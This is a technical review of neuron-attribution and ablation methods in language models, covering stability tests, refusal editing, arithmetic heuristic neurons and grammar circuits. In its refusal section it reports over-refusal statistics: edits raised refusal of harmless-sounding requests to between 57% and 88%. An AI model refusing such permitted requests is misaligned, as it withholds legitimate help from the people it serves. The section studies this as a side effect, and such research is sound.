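Researchers often check a ranking by recomputing it on different data. Eswar and colleagues measured the stability of each method's ranking as the rank correlation between scores from eight passages and scores from all 128. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. Mean activation's ranking hardly changed with more data, yet removing the 30% of neurons it ranked lowest destroyed the model's performance.

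A score that depends little on the text will be stable even if it ranks neurons badly. For example, ranking rows by their position in the model's file would give a stability of exactly 1. Wanda's scores depend heavily on the weights, which are the same for every passage. Removing the rows it ranked as "safe" did more damage when the scores came from 128 passages than when they came from eight.

Instability still matters if the claim is about particular neurons, as it was for the sparse classifiers that selected hallucination neurons. In this audit, integrated gradients was more stable than LRP, and removing the neurons it ranked lowest did less damage. Stability and validity are separate properties, so researchers need to test both.

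### Random rows and layer-matched rows

Removing random rows shows how much damage to expect from an uninformed choice. But a selector could beat random removal just by avoiding fragile layers, even if it chose badly within each layer. A layer-matched control tests for this by removing as many rows from each layer as the selector does, but choosing them at random within the layer.

| Perplexity, bottom 30% removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
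|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, same layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same layers | 459 | 649 |

Integrated gradients clearly chooses better rows within layers than chance does. In both models, though, removing random rows from the same layers did less damage than removing the rows LRP ranked as safe, so LRP's advantage over unrestricted random removal comes from how many rows it takes from each layer. Eswar and colleagues don't discuss this weakness in LRP because they compare these controls with the consensus ranking, which beats both.

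### Does removal create unfamiliar states?

Removing rows can put a network into states it never encountered in training. The damage may then come from the unfamiliar state and tell us little about what the rows normally do. Researchers who test the importance of input features sometimes retrain the network after each removal to avoid this problem.

Eswar and colleagues give four reasons why general damage to the model doesn't explain their results. Both ends of a ranking lose the same number of rows, so general damage should cancel out in the gap. Random removal gives a negative gap in four of the five models, so removal alone doesn't produce the pattern. In the refusal test, editing random rows from the same layers doesn't have the same effect as editing the selected ones. Finally, the refusal edits make the model refuse more often while largely preserving its other abilities, which general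 damage wouldn't do.

Together these reasons show that the choice of rows matters, which is enough for comparing selectors. However, the argument that the shock of zeroing cancels out is weaker than the others. Zeroing a row whose output is usually large moves the network further from its normal states than zeroing one whose output is usually near zero, so the shock may differ between the two ends of the ranking. Even an equal shock would cancel only in the ratio of the two perplexities, not in the gap between them. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding 1 to the loss at both ends multiplies the gap by about 2.7. Replacing each output with its mean would be a gentler test than zeroing it.

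### Removing rows to make a model refuse

The second test asks whether a selector can find rows for a particular behaviour. For each prompt $x$, Eswar and colleagues compute a refusal margin:

$$m(x) = \text{mean logit of refusal openings} - \text{mean logit of compliant openings}$$

Logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens. The openings include the first token of "Unfortunately" for refusal and of "Sure" for compliance. LRP or integrated gradients then gives each row a signed share of the margin. A negative share means the row pushes the model towards complying.

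They average the size of the negative shares over 64 harmful prompts and, separately, over 64 matched harmless ones. After converting both averages to percentile ranks $r$ within each layer, they score row $i$ by

$$S_i = r_i^{\text{harmful}} - r_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, r_i^{\text{text}}$$

The last term protects rows that matter for predicting ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Suppose row A has ranks of 0.95 on harmful prompts and 0.90 on harmless ones, and row B has 0.80 and 0.20. Scoring on harmful prompts alone would put A first. The contrast is 0.05 for A and 0.60 for B, so B ranks first because it promotes compliance mainly with harmful requests.

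Removing the highest-scoring rows raised LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on hateful requests from 48.8% to 82.4% with LRP and 84.4% with integrated gradients, while the model refused under 2% of the matched harmless prompts. These figures are the best of 36 settings for $\lambda$ and the number of rows, so they are somewhat optimistic, though nearby settings gave broadly similar rates.

Removing rows by mean activation had the opposite effect and lowered refusal of hateful requests to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues think this removed active rows that refusal depends on. But they computed mean activation without contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so the comparison varies both the score and whether a contrast is used. A fairer baseline would have subtracted mean activation on harmless prompts from mean activation on harmful ones.

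The layer-matched control gives the main evidence that the choice of rows matters. Here are the shares of harmful requests refused after the LRP edits and after removing random rows from the same layers:

| Type of request | Rows removed | LRP rows | Random rows, same layers | Perplexity after LRP edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 13 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 13 |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 13 |
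| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 40 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 50 |

The differences are large, but the control isn't matched for general importance. The LRP edit avoids rows that the model needs for ordinary text, while the random edits include them. In a separate run, removing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32 and cut accuracy on school maths problems from 51% to zero. The random edits may therefore fail partly because the damaged model can no longer write a proper refusal. A stricter control would use random rows matched to the LRP rows by layer and $r^{\text{text}}$.

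The edits also did damage that didn't show up in perplexity. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits made the models refuse more but cut their maths accuracy to zero.

Because the method selects rows by how refusals begin, it could produce only refusal-like openings. Eswar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The attribution edits led to refusal rates of 76% to 98% on its hate and crime requests. But removing random rows led to rates of 78% and 84% on the same requests, so high refusal on SorryBench doesn't distinguish the attributed rows from random ones.

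### Different rows, the same refusal

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but mostly through different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows under each method. Rows on both lists made up 3% to 6% of the distinct rows across the two lists, against about 0.5% for a random list. For two lists of equal length, this means each shares about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other, not the three to six in every hundred that Eswar and colleagues describe.

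They conclude that refusal is redundant, so many sets of rows can produce it. A smaller core of rows common to these sets could also be responsible. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 1% is about 13,800 rows, so the two lists for hate share roughly 1,500. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared rows from each list, would show whether the two sets work independently.

Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows are sufficient and specific. They explicitly do not claim that the rows are necessary or form a unique mechanism, and they add that anyone who reads a selector's top rows as the mechanism needs evidence that those rows are necessary.

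These rows favour compliance in the unedited model, and the model refuses once they are removed. The components that carry out that refusal must be among those that remain, so this result doesn't justify calling the removed rows refusal components. The rows are also less concentrated in the MLP than the paper suggests. Gate and up rows make up 77.6% of LRP's top 1% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but they are 66.7% of all rows.

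### Judging methods by their agreement

When nobody knows the right neurons, another option is to trust the ones that several methods select. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a score and compared six ways of finding neurons for linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, in BERT and two related models. The "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output.

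They had good reason to replace classifier accuracy, the usual measure. A classifier that used 100 random neurons from BERT identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, close to the 95% to 98% for selected neurons. Their simplest replacement, AvgOverlap, averages the overlap between a method's top neurons and those of each other method, again measured as a share of the neurons in either list. A second score, NeuronVote, gives more weight to neurons near the top of the lists.

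The difference-in-means ranking scored highest on BERT, with an AvgOverlap of 0.269, and the Gaussian probe scored lowest of the six, with 0.086. Random selection scored 0.021. Difference-in-means also did better than the Gaussian probe in Antverg and Belinkov's interventions on BERT, so in this case the method with the higher agreement score was the better one.

AvgOverlap can also give worse methods higher scores. Fan and colleagues warn that similar methods can form a "lobby" that outvotes a method with a different and perhaps better answer. For example, if we apply AvgOverlap to the attention rows that five selectors in the refusal audit would remove first from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda scores 0.42, mean activation 0.41, magnitude 0.35, integrated gradients 0.20 and LRP 0.15. The three selectors that do the most damage when their lowest-ranked rows are removed get the highest scores, because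 all three depend on the size of weights or activations.

Agreement between two different kinds of method may be more informative. When Eswar and colleagues removed only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients ranked in their bottom 30%, perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B rose only from 10.6 to 10.7. But the overlap between the rankings implies that this set contains only about 20% of the rows, so the result isn't directly comparable with the consensus figure of 66.1 at 30% removal.

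The same problem affects the paper's claim that rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal. Removing the rows that only LRP selected gave a perplexity of 28.0. If the removed set contains just those rows, it is about 10% of the model. Removing 10% of the model by consensus gave a perplexity of 16.2.

### Activation and causal selection in vision-language models

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared activation scores with its own causal method, HONES, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that answer questions about images. HONES first identifies the attention heads that matter to a task by replacing each head's output with the mean of the other heads in its layer and measuring the drop in performance. It then disrupts the most important heads one at a time and records how much each MLP neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer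 falls. A neuron scores zero if its contribution stays the same when those heads are disrupted.

They silenced the top 1% of neurons under each ranking. These are the relative drops in accuracy at answering questions about images:

| Ranking | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of firing frequency | 3.2% | −2.4% |
| Firing frequency | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
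| HONES without the heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

HONES also caused the largest drops on captioning and on matching images with text. For reading text in images, each of the three activation methods has the same published figures for both models, which looks like a copying error.

Most of the activation scores beat random selection, but they are unreliable. In Qwen, mean activation did nearly as well as a gradient-based method, which caused a drop of 24.5%. In LLaVA, it did far worse than the gradient-based method, which caused a drop of 20.8%. The version of HONES without the heads shows that measuring a neuron's direct contribution to the answer isn't enough by itself, and that most of the improvement comes from the intervention on the heads.

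However, a large drop doesn't show that the neurons are specific to the task. Wang and colleagues found that removing neurons selected for several tasks usually caused a larger drop than removing those selected for only one. Judging methods by the size of the drop can therefore favour the ones that select neurons every task needs.

### Combining scores over tokens

A neuron in a language model has a separate score at each token, and the analyst has to combine these before ranking neurons. The choice of rule can decide which neuron comes first, even when the scores are the same:

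| Neuron | Scores on four tokens | Maximum | Mean | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.9, −0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.27 |

The maximum selects A, the mean selects B and the norm selects C. If effects on different tokens add together, C has no net effect on the output. The maximum works well for a neuron that matters at one word, but it leaves out any opposing effect elsewhere.

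Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, chose the maximum of gradient times activation because a question about a culture may contain only a few relevant words. As in the refusal audit, they used a contrast, subtracting each neuron's score on a version of the prompt that kept the instructions and answer options but removed the question. They then discarded neurons that scored highly on exercises where the model only had to repeat a country's name.

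In Gemma 3 12B, suppressing the 8,087 selected neurons cut accuracy on questions about everyday life in different cultures from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Suppressing the same number of random neurons left it at 63.6%. Accuracy on a general commonsense test fell only from 79.7% to 75.1%. But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the commonsense test fell from 76.7% to 52.0%, so the neurons selected there weren't specific to culture. The selected neurons in Gemma are mostly in early and middle MLP layers, so a layer-matched control is worth running here too.

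Yamamoto and colleagues call these neurons "culture-general", but the top-scoring one in Gemma had a positive score on only 29% of the questions they examined. The name describes the neuron's total score over a varied dataset better than its role in any one answer.

### Removing part of a neuron's range

Zeroing a neuron removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the behaviour under study. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried to limit this by zeroing a neuron only when its activation falls in the range typical of one category. If the neuron's activation on that category has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the range is

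$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on sports news and 0.5 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. The sports range is 1.5 to 2.5, so masking activations in that range affects almost no business stories. If the business average were 1.5 instead, the same mask would affect about half of them. The method therefore depends on how far apart the neuron's average activations are for the two categories.

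Haider and colleagues tested it on coordinates of the second-to-last layer's output, selecting those with the highest activations for a category. They masked 30% of the coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B and 50% in GPT-2. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target category and for the others:

| Model and task | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
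|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Range masking suppressed the target category about as well as whole-neuron masking and did less damage to the other categories. It also disturbed Llama's general text prediction less. With neurons selected for news topics, range masking raised perplexity from 7.0 to 8.0, while whole-neuron masking raised it to 12.8. But Llama still lost 48 to 66 points on the other topics under range masking, so the ranges for different topics probably overlap in many neurons.

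Whole-neuron ablation can therefore overstate how closely a neuron is tied to one behaviour, because it also disrupts the neuron's other uses. The same may be true of the refusal edits, which zero each row on every input and so reduce the model's maths ability. Zeroing those rows only in the range typical of harmful requests would show how much of that loss is avoidable.

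## Neuron circuits for arithmetic and grammar

Researchers have got furthest in going from a ranking of neurons to a description of the mechanism on two tasks, simple arithmetic and subject-verb agreement. For both, it is easy to write thousands of controlled prompts that each have one correct answer.

### Finding and labelling arithmetic neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents every number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step.

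They started with whole MLP layers and attention heads. For each prompt, they picked a random second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied one component's activation from the second run into the first. They scored the component by

$$E = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the correct answer, $r'$ is the second prompt's answer, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after patching. The score is 0 if patching changes nothing. Both terms are ratios, so a few prompts can dominate the average. If the probability of $r'$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, while a fall for $r$ from 0.9 to 0.45 gives a ratio of only 2. The choice seems to have done little harm, because the same components came out on top when Nikankin and colleagues used logits instead.

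A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards compute the answer. For each of the four operations, the researchers patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and kept the 200 in each layer with the largest average effect. That is about 1.4% of each layer's neurons, or 3,200 neurons per operation.

The operations share more neurons than the paper suggests. It describes about 45% of each operation's neurons as unique to that operation. But on average, 54% of all the neurons on two operations' lists appear on both. Each list therefore shares about 70% of its neurons with the other, so at most about 30% can be unique.

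To label a neuron, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and compared these activations with a list of simple patterns. A pattern might be a range, a remainder or a particular digit, in one of the two numbers or in the answer. For patterns in the answer, they also multiplied the activation by how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes the correct answer. If $k$ prompts fit a pattern, the score is the share of the neuron's top $k$ prompts that fit it, and the neuron gets the label if the score is at least 0.6. For example, 7,936 additions have an answer from 240 to 270, so a neuron gets that label if at least 4,762 of its top 7,936 prompts have an answer in that range.

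By this rule, 91% of the selected neurons received at least one label. However, broad patterns reach the threshold much more easily. A neuron that ranked prompts at random would score about 0.5 for "the first number is even", because half the prompts fit, but only 0.08 for a particular remainder when dividing by 13. Even narrow labels can be approximate. One subtraction neuron has the label "answer divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 16.

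### One sum, several heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues give four examples of addition neurons. The table applies their labels to 47 + 207 = 254.

| Neuron | Labels | Do they fit this sum? | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, 10226 | First number 0–50; first number 0–100; second number 0–100 | Only those for the first number | 922, 169, 322 and others with no obvious pattern |
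| Layer 17, 1463 | First number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5; so does the second | Both | Mostly numbers ending in 2 |
| Layer 31, 9208 | Answer 240–270; answer 250–300; answer has tens digit 5 | All three | 250 to 259 |
| Layer 31, 2919 | Answer has tens digit 6; answer ends in 64 | Neither | 164, 163, 464 and similar |

Only neuron 9208 promotes the answer directly. The neurons in layers 16 and 17 respond to features of the two numbers and don't promote 254, so they probably supply information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics.

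Neuron 9208 can't distinguish 254 from 255 by much, so the model needs other neurons to settle the last digit. Suppose that three neurons each add one unit to the logit of every number that fits their pattern:

| Pattern | 244 | 253 | 254 | 255 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 240–270 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

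The model produces the correct answer even though no single neuron identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a memorised table of sums.

Last-digit neurons exist in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues computed attribution scores for 10,000 additions in this model. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found a neuron whose score separated sums ending in that digit from other sums with an AUROC between 0.939 and 0.999. They also looked for neurons that matched the sum's remainder on division by each number from 2 to 9, but found neurons with a high AUROC only for 2 and 5. Nikankin and colleagues assign labels for divisors such as 7 and 13, but their labels cover the two numbers being added as well as the answer, so the results don't directly conflict.

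These labels leave part of the computation unexplained. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 4 must receive some signal about the last digit of the sum, and computing that digit is much of the problem. Nikankin and colleagues found first-layer neurons that respond to features of single numbers, such as a last digit of 8, but they didn't trace how later neurons combine these features into a feature of the answer.

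### Testing the labels by ablation

A correct label should predict which prompts a neuron affects. Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons with a given label and tested 100 prompts that fit the label and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually fell less on the others. The bag of heuristics predicts a partial drop, because the remaining neurons still make the right answer more likely.

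For each prompt, they then listed the labels that fit it and zeroed the neurons that matched those labels best. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons with labels that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

This control is stronger than neurons drawn at random from the whole layer, because all the neurons in it matter to arithmetic. But a neuron whose label doesn't fit a prompt is probably almost inactive on that prompt, so zeroing it changes little. The experiment therefore shows that the labels predict when neurons are active. Showing that the pattern itself matters would require control neurons that are as active on the prompt as the neurons whose labels fit it.

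The account predicts errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, though the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the sum appears as a word problem or as Python code. In each of three Llama models, they ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those common to all three rankings. For addition in Llama-3-8B, that left 784 neurons.

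Within the later MLP layers, the shared neurons were close to sufficient for addition and subtraction. Replacing every other neuron's activation in those layers with its mean left the correct answer with nearly all of its normalised logit. Removing only the shared neurons made that logit fall rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using the method of Nikankin and colleagues, and grouped the labels into families such as "answer range" and "remainder of one number". A neuron can belong to several families. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the values expected if the labels were shuffled among the neurons:

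| Operation | Same families in all three formats | Shuffled | Average overlap between two formats | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the neurons consistently keep the same roles. The agreement is well above chance, but addition was the only operation for which more than half of the neurons had identical families in all three formats. The high overlap for multiplication is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffled labels already give 0.57. Exact agreement is a strict test, since a small change in a score near 0.6 can add or remove a family. But the test is lenient about changes within a family. A neuron that responded to answers of 240–270 in symbols and 500–530 in code would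 count as keeping its role, because both labels belong to the "answer range" family.

In another experiment, they took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With neurons drawn from the top 50 per layer in each format, this corrected more than 97% of the model's errors on addition and subtraction problems written in symbols, and 80% to 85% of those on multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

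Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from using a different one. The transfer shows that the formats use these neurons in compatible ways. But the neurons are in the layers that write the answer, so copying their activations may just copy "254" into the failed run. The original error could have arisen earlier, for example because an attention head moved the wrong number to the last position. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their colour puzzles by applying the same shift to every puzzle.

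### Neurons that gradient estimates miss

To save time, Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching to reduce each layer's 14,336 neurons to 2,000 candidates, then patched only those. Exact patching can rule out a candidate whose effect the gradient overestimated, but it can't recover a neuron left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons that attribution patching misses important neurons and designed a modified version, AtP\*, to miss fewer.

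One reason is saturation in attention. A head distributes its attention over earlier tokens using a softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is only 0.000045. If a patch lowers the first score from 10 to −10, the gradient predicts a change in weight of −0.0009. The true change is almost −1, because nearly all the weight moves to the other token.

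AtP\* recomputes the softmax, instead of using its slope, when it patches a head's queries or keys, the vectors that determine the attention scores. It still scores neurons further upstream with the ordinary gradient, so it can miss a neuron whose main effect is to change where a saturated head attends.

The other reason is that a neuron's effects along different paths can cancel on a single input. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 of a four-layer model raises the correct answer's logit by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through layer 3, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient estimates the second path's effect as −1.9 instead of −1.5, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the neuron may drop off the shortlist. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts doesn't help, because the effects have already cancelled within each prompt.

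AtP\* addresses this by running one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute results. In the example, blocking layers 2, 3 and 4 in turn gives 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, for an average of 0.73. This average ranks the neuron high enough for exact patching to test it, though it no longer estimates the neuron's total effect.

RelP, as Arora and colleagues use it, changes the gradient. It freezes the ratio at each nonlinearity, which handles saturated neurons, and treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step as constants at their values on the current input.

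For gated MLPs, RelP needs one more rule, which halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Suppose the two parts of a gated neuron are $3x$ and $2x$ for an input $x$, so that its activation is $6x^2$. At $x=1$ the activation is 6 and the slope is 12, so input times gradient gives 12, twice the activation. Without the rule, a path through two gated layers would count four times.

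RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a head attends. It also still adds positive and negative paths together, so it can miss the neuron in the cancellation example.

### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers trace circuits through sparse-autoencoder features because they expect single neurons to be too numerous and too mixed in meaning. Arora and colleagues tested this on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, using Llama 3.1 8B:

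- "The parents" followed by "are"
- "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have"
- "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does"
- "The athlete that the managers" followed by "like"

Each sentence had a partner that differed in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural. The researchers kept the top-ranked units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs per task. They measured faithfulness and also completeness, which they define as the share of the behaviour that remains after removing the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

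With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits. With RelP, the neuron circuits were as sparse as the feature circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, averaged over the four tasks. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a neuron that appears at two positions counts twice toward the 200. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

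This removes one argument for replacing neurons with learned features, at least for agreement. Using neurons also avoids the error term that an autoencoder leaves when it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which nobody can interpret. But a small circuit may still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues traced connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

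Automatic descriptions of neurons don't yet solve this problem. One neuron in the arithmetic experiment separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but another model's description of it was about the word "and" before lists.

Interventions can be more informative. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires identifying Texas and then its capital, Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and selected 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as we would expect if those neurons carried the intermediate step. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state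 instead of its capital.

For the "state" group, however, none of the changes tested altered the model's first choice. The explanation also omits the other 234 neurons, and selecting neurons by their descriptions would have excluded any that were important but poorly described.

### Assigning neurons to a route

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* also tests which attention head carries each neuron's signal. The study follows subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B during training, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". To choose the right verb form, the model has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the end of the phrase.

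Accuracy was already 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and was 94.8% at the end, after 143,000. During that time, the most important carrier in the circuit changed from head 7 in layer 15 (L15 H7) to head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7). The researchers wanted to know whether the neurons had changed routes too.

They measured agreement by the gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are". On singular subjects, the final model had a gap of 3.48, so "is" was typically about 32 times as likely as "are". On the matching plurals, the gap was −3.48. If $G^b$ is the gap on the original sentences, $G^s$ the gap on their partners and $G^{n \leftarrow s}$ the gap after giving neuron $n$ its activation from the partner, the neuron's sufficiency is

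$$\text{Suff}(n) = \frac{G^b - G^{n \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the subject. To find how much of the effect passes through head $h$, the researchers repeat the patch while holding that head's signal from the neuron's position at its original value:

$$\text{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ \text{block}(h))$$

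The study doesn't list these values for individual neurons, so the following numbers are invented. If $G^b = 3.5$ and $G^s = -3.5$, the denominator is 7.

| Intervention | Gap | Sufficiency | Lost by blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the neuron | 2.80 | 10% | |
| Patch it, block L13 H7 | 3.29 | 3% | 7 points |
| Patch it, block L15 H7 | 3.01 | 7% | 3 points |
| Patch it, block both | 3.43 | 1% | 9 points |

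The neuron sends 7 points of its effect through L13 H7 and 3 through L15 H7, so the study would assign 7/(7+3) = 70% of it to the L13 route. For a neuron that comes after the heads, the researchers instead patch the head, then restore the neuron's original activation and measure how much of the head's effect disappears.

At each stage of training, they applied this test to the 32 neurons with the highest positive RelP scores across the subject, the preposition and the final position. They counted a neuron as belonging to either route if blocking both heads together removed at least 5% of its effect; in the example, blocking them removes 90%. Early in training, most neurons used L15 H7. Some then used both heads, and by the end most used L13 H7.

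The 5% threshold only set the colours of neurons in a diagram, but the colours could mislead a reader who took them literally. If blocking removed just 6% of a neuron's effect, all of it through L13 H7, the diagram would show the neuron as belonging only to that route. The other 94% might pass through a head that the test didn't block, such as L15 H2, which remained the second most important carrier.

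### An 18-neuron circuit and its limits

For the fully trained model, the same study describes a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, L13 H7. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plurals. One has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.10 on singular nouns and on other words. The head carries this signal to the final position, where three neurons promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. Replacing the activations of those five with their means widened the gap by 24.7%.

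Replacing the activations of the whole circuit with their means removed 78% of the gap, and patching in its activations from the partner sentence produced 83% of the full change. The circuit worked about as well on sentences from Wikipedia and on nouns and verbs that the researchers hadn't used to find it. But when they added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", patching produced only 42% of the full change. The researchers suggest that the neurons at the end may be specific to predictions that follow a noun.

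Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a described mechanism, because the study identifies what activates the neurons, what carries their signal and how that signal changes the verb. However, it leaves out the first MLP layer, which may be where the model computes the subject's number, because removing that layer damaged the model's predictions too broadly.

The routing result depends on the initial RelP ranking, since the researchers tested only neurons that scored highly. By requiring positive scores, they probably excluded neurons that oppose agreement, although the final circuit contains five such neurons. Their version of RelP also blocks the gradient through other MLP layers, so it underrates neurons that act mainly through later neurons. When they removed this restriction, the top 50 kept 42 of its neurons, but the top 1,024 kept only 356.

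The top of the ranking is therefore fairly stable, which supports the account of the trained model. The evidence about early training is weaker. After 2,000 steps, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position alone to account for half of the agreement behaviour, compared with 31 at the end of training. A sample of 32 covers only a small part of that early circuit, and the lower-ranked neurons may have used other routes. Applying the same blocking test to a random sample of the lower-ranked neurons would test this.

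## Averaging over a task: merged mechanisms and false differences

The grammar circuit in Pythia-1B depends on which attention head carries each neuron's signal, so a list of neurons alone wouldn't describe it. Many researchers therefore also score the connections between components. They usually average these scores over a task and report one circuit for it. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the average can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Repeated searches can also return different circuits for a single mechanism, which can make one mechanism look like several.

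### Scoring connections

In a transformer, each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the model's running state, and later components take the total as input. The input to a component $v$ is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier component $u$. Each term corresponds to the edge from $u$ to $v$. Patching this edge replaces the term with its value from another prompt, while all other components still receive $u$'s original output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time is slow.

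Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to estimate all these effects together. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge by

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. If $u$'s output changes by $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the score is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the edges with the highest averages.

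*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes summing an edge's scores over all positions in the prompt before averaging over prompts. Opposite scores at different positions then cancel within a prompt, as they can for single neurons.

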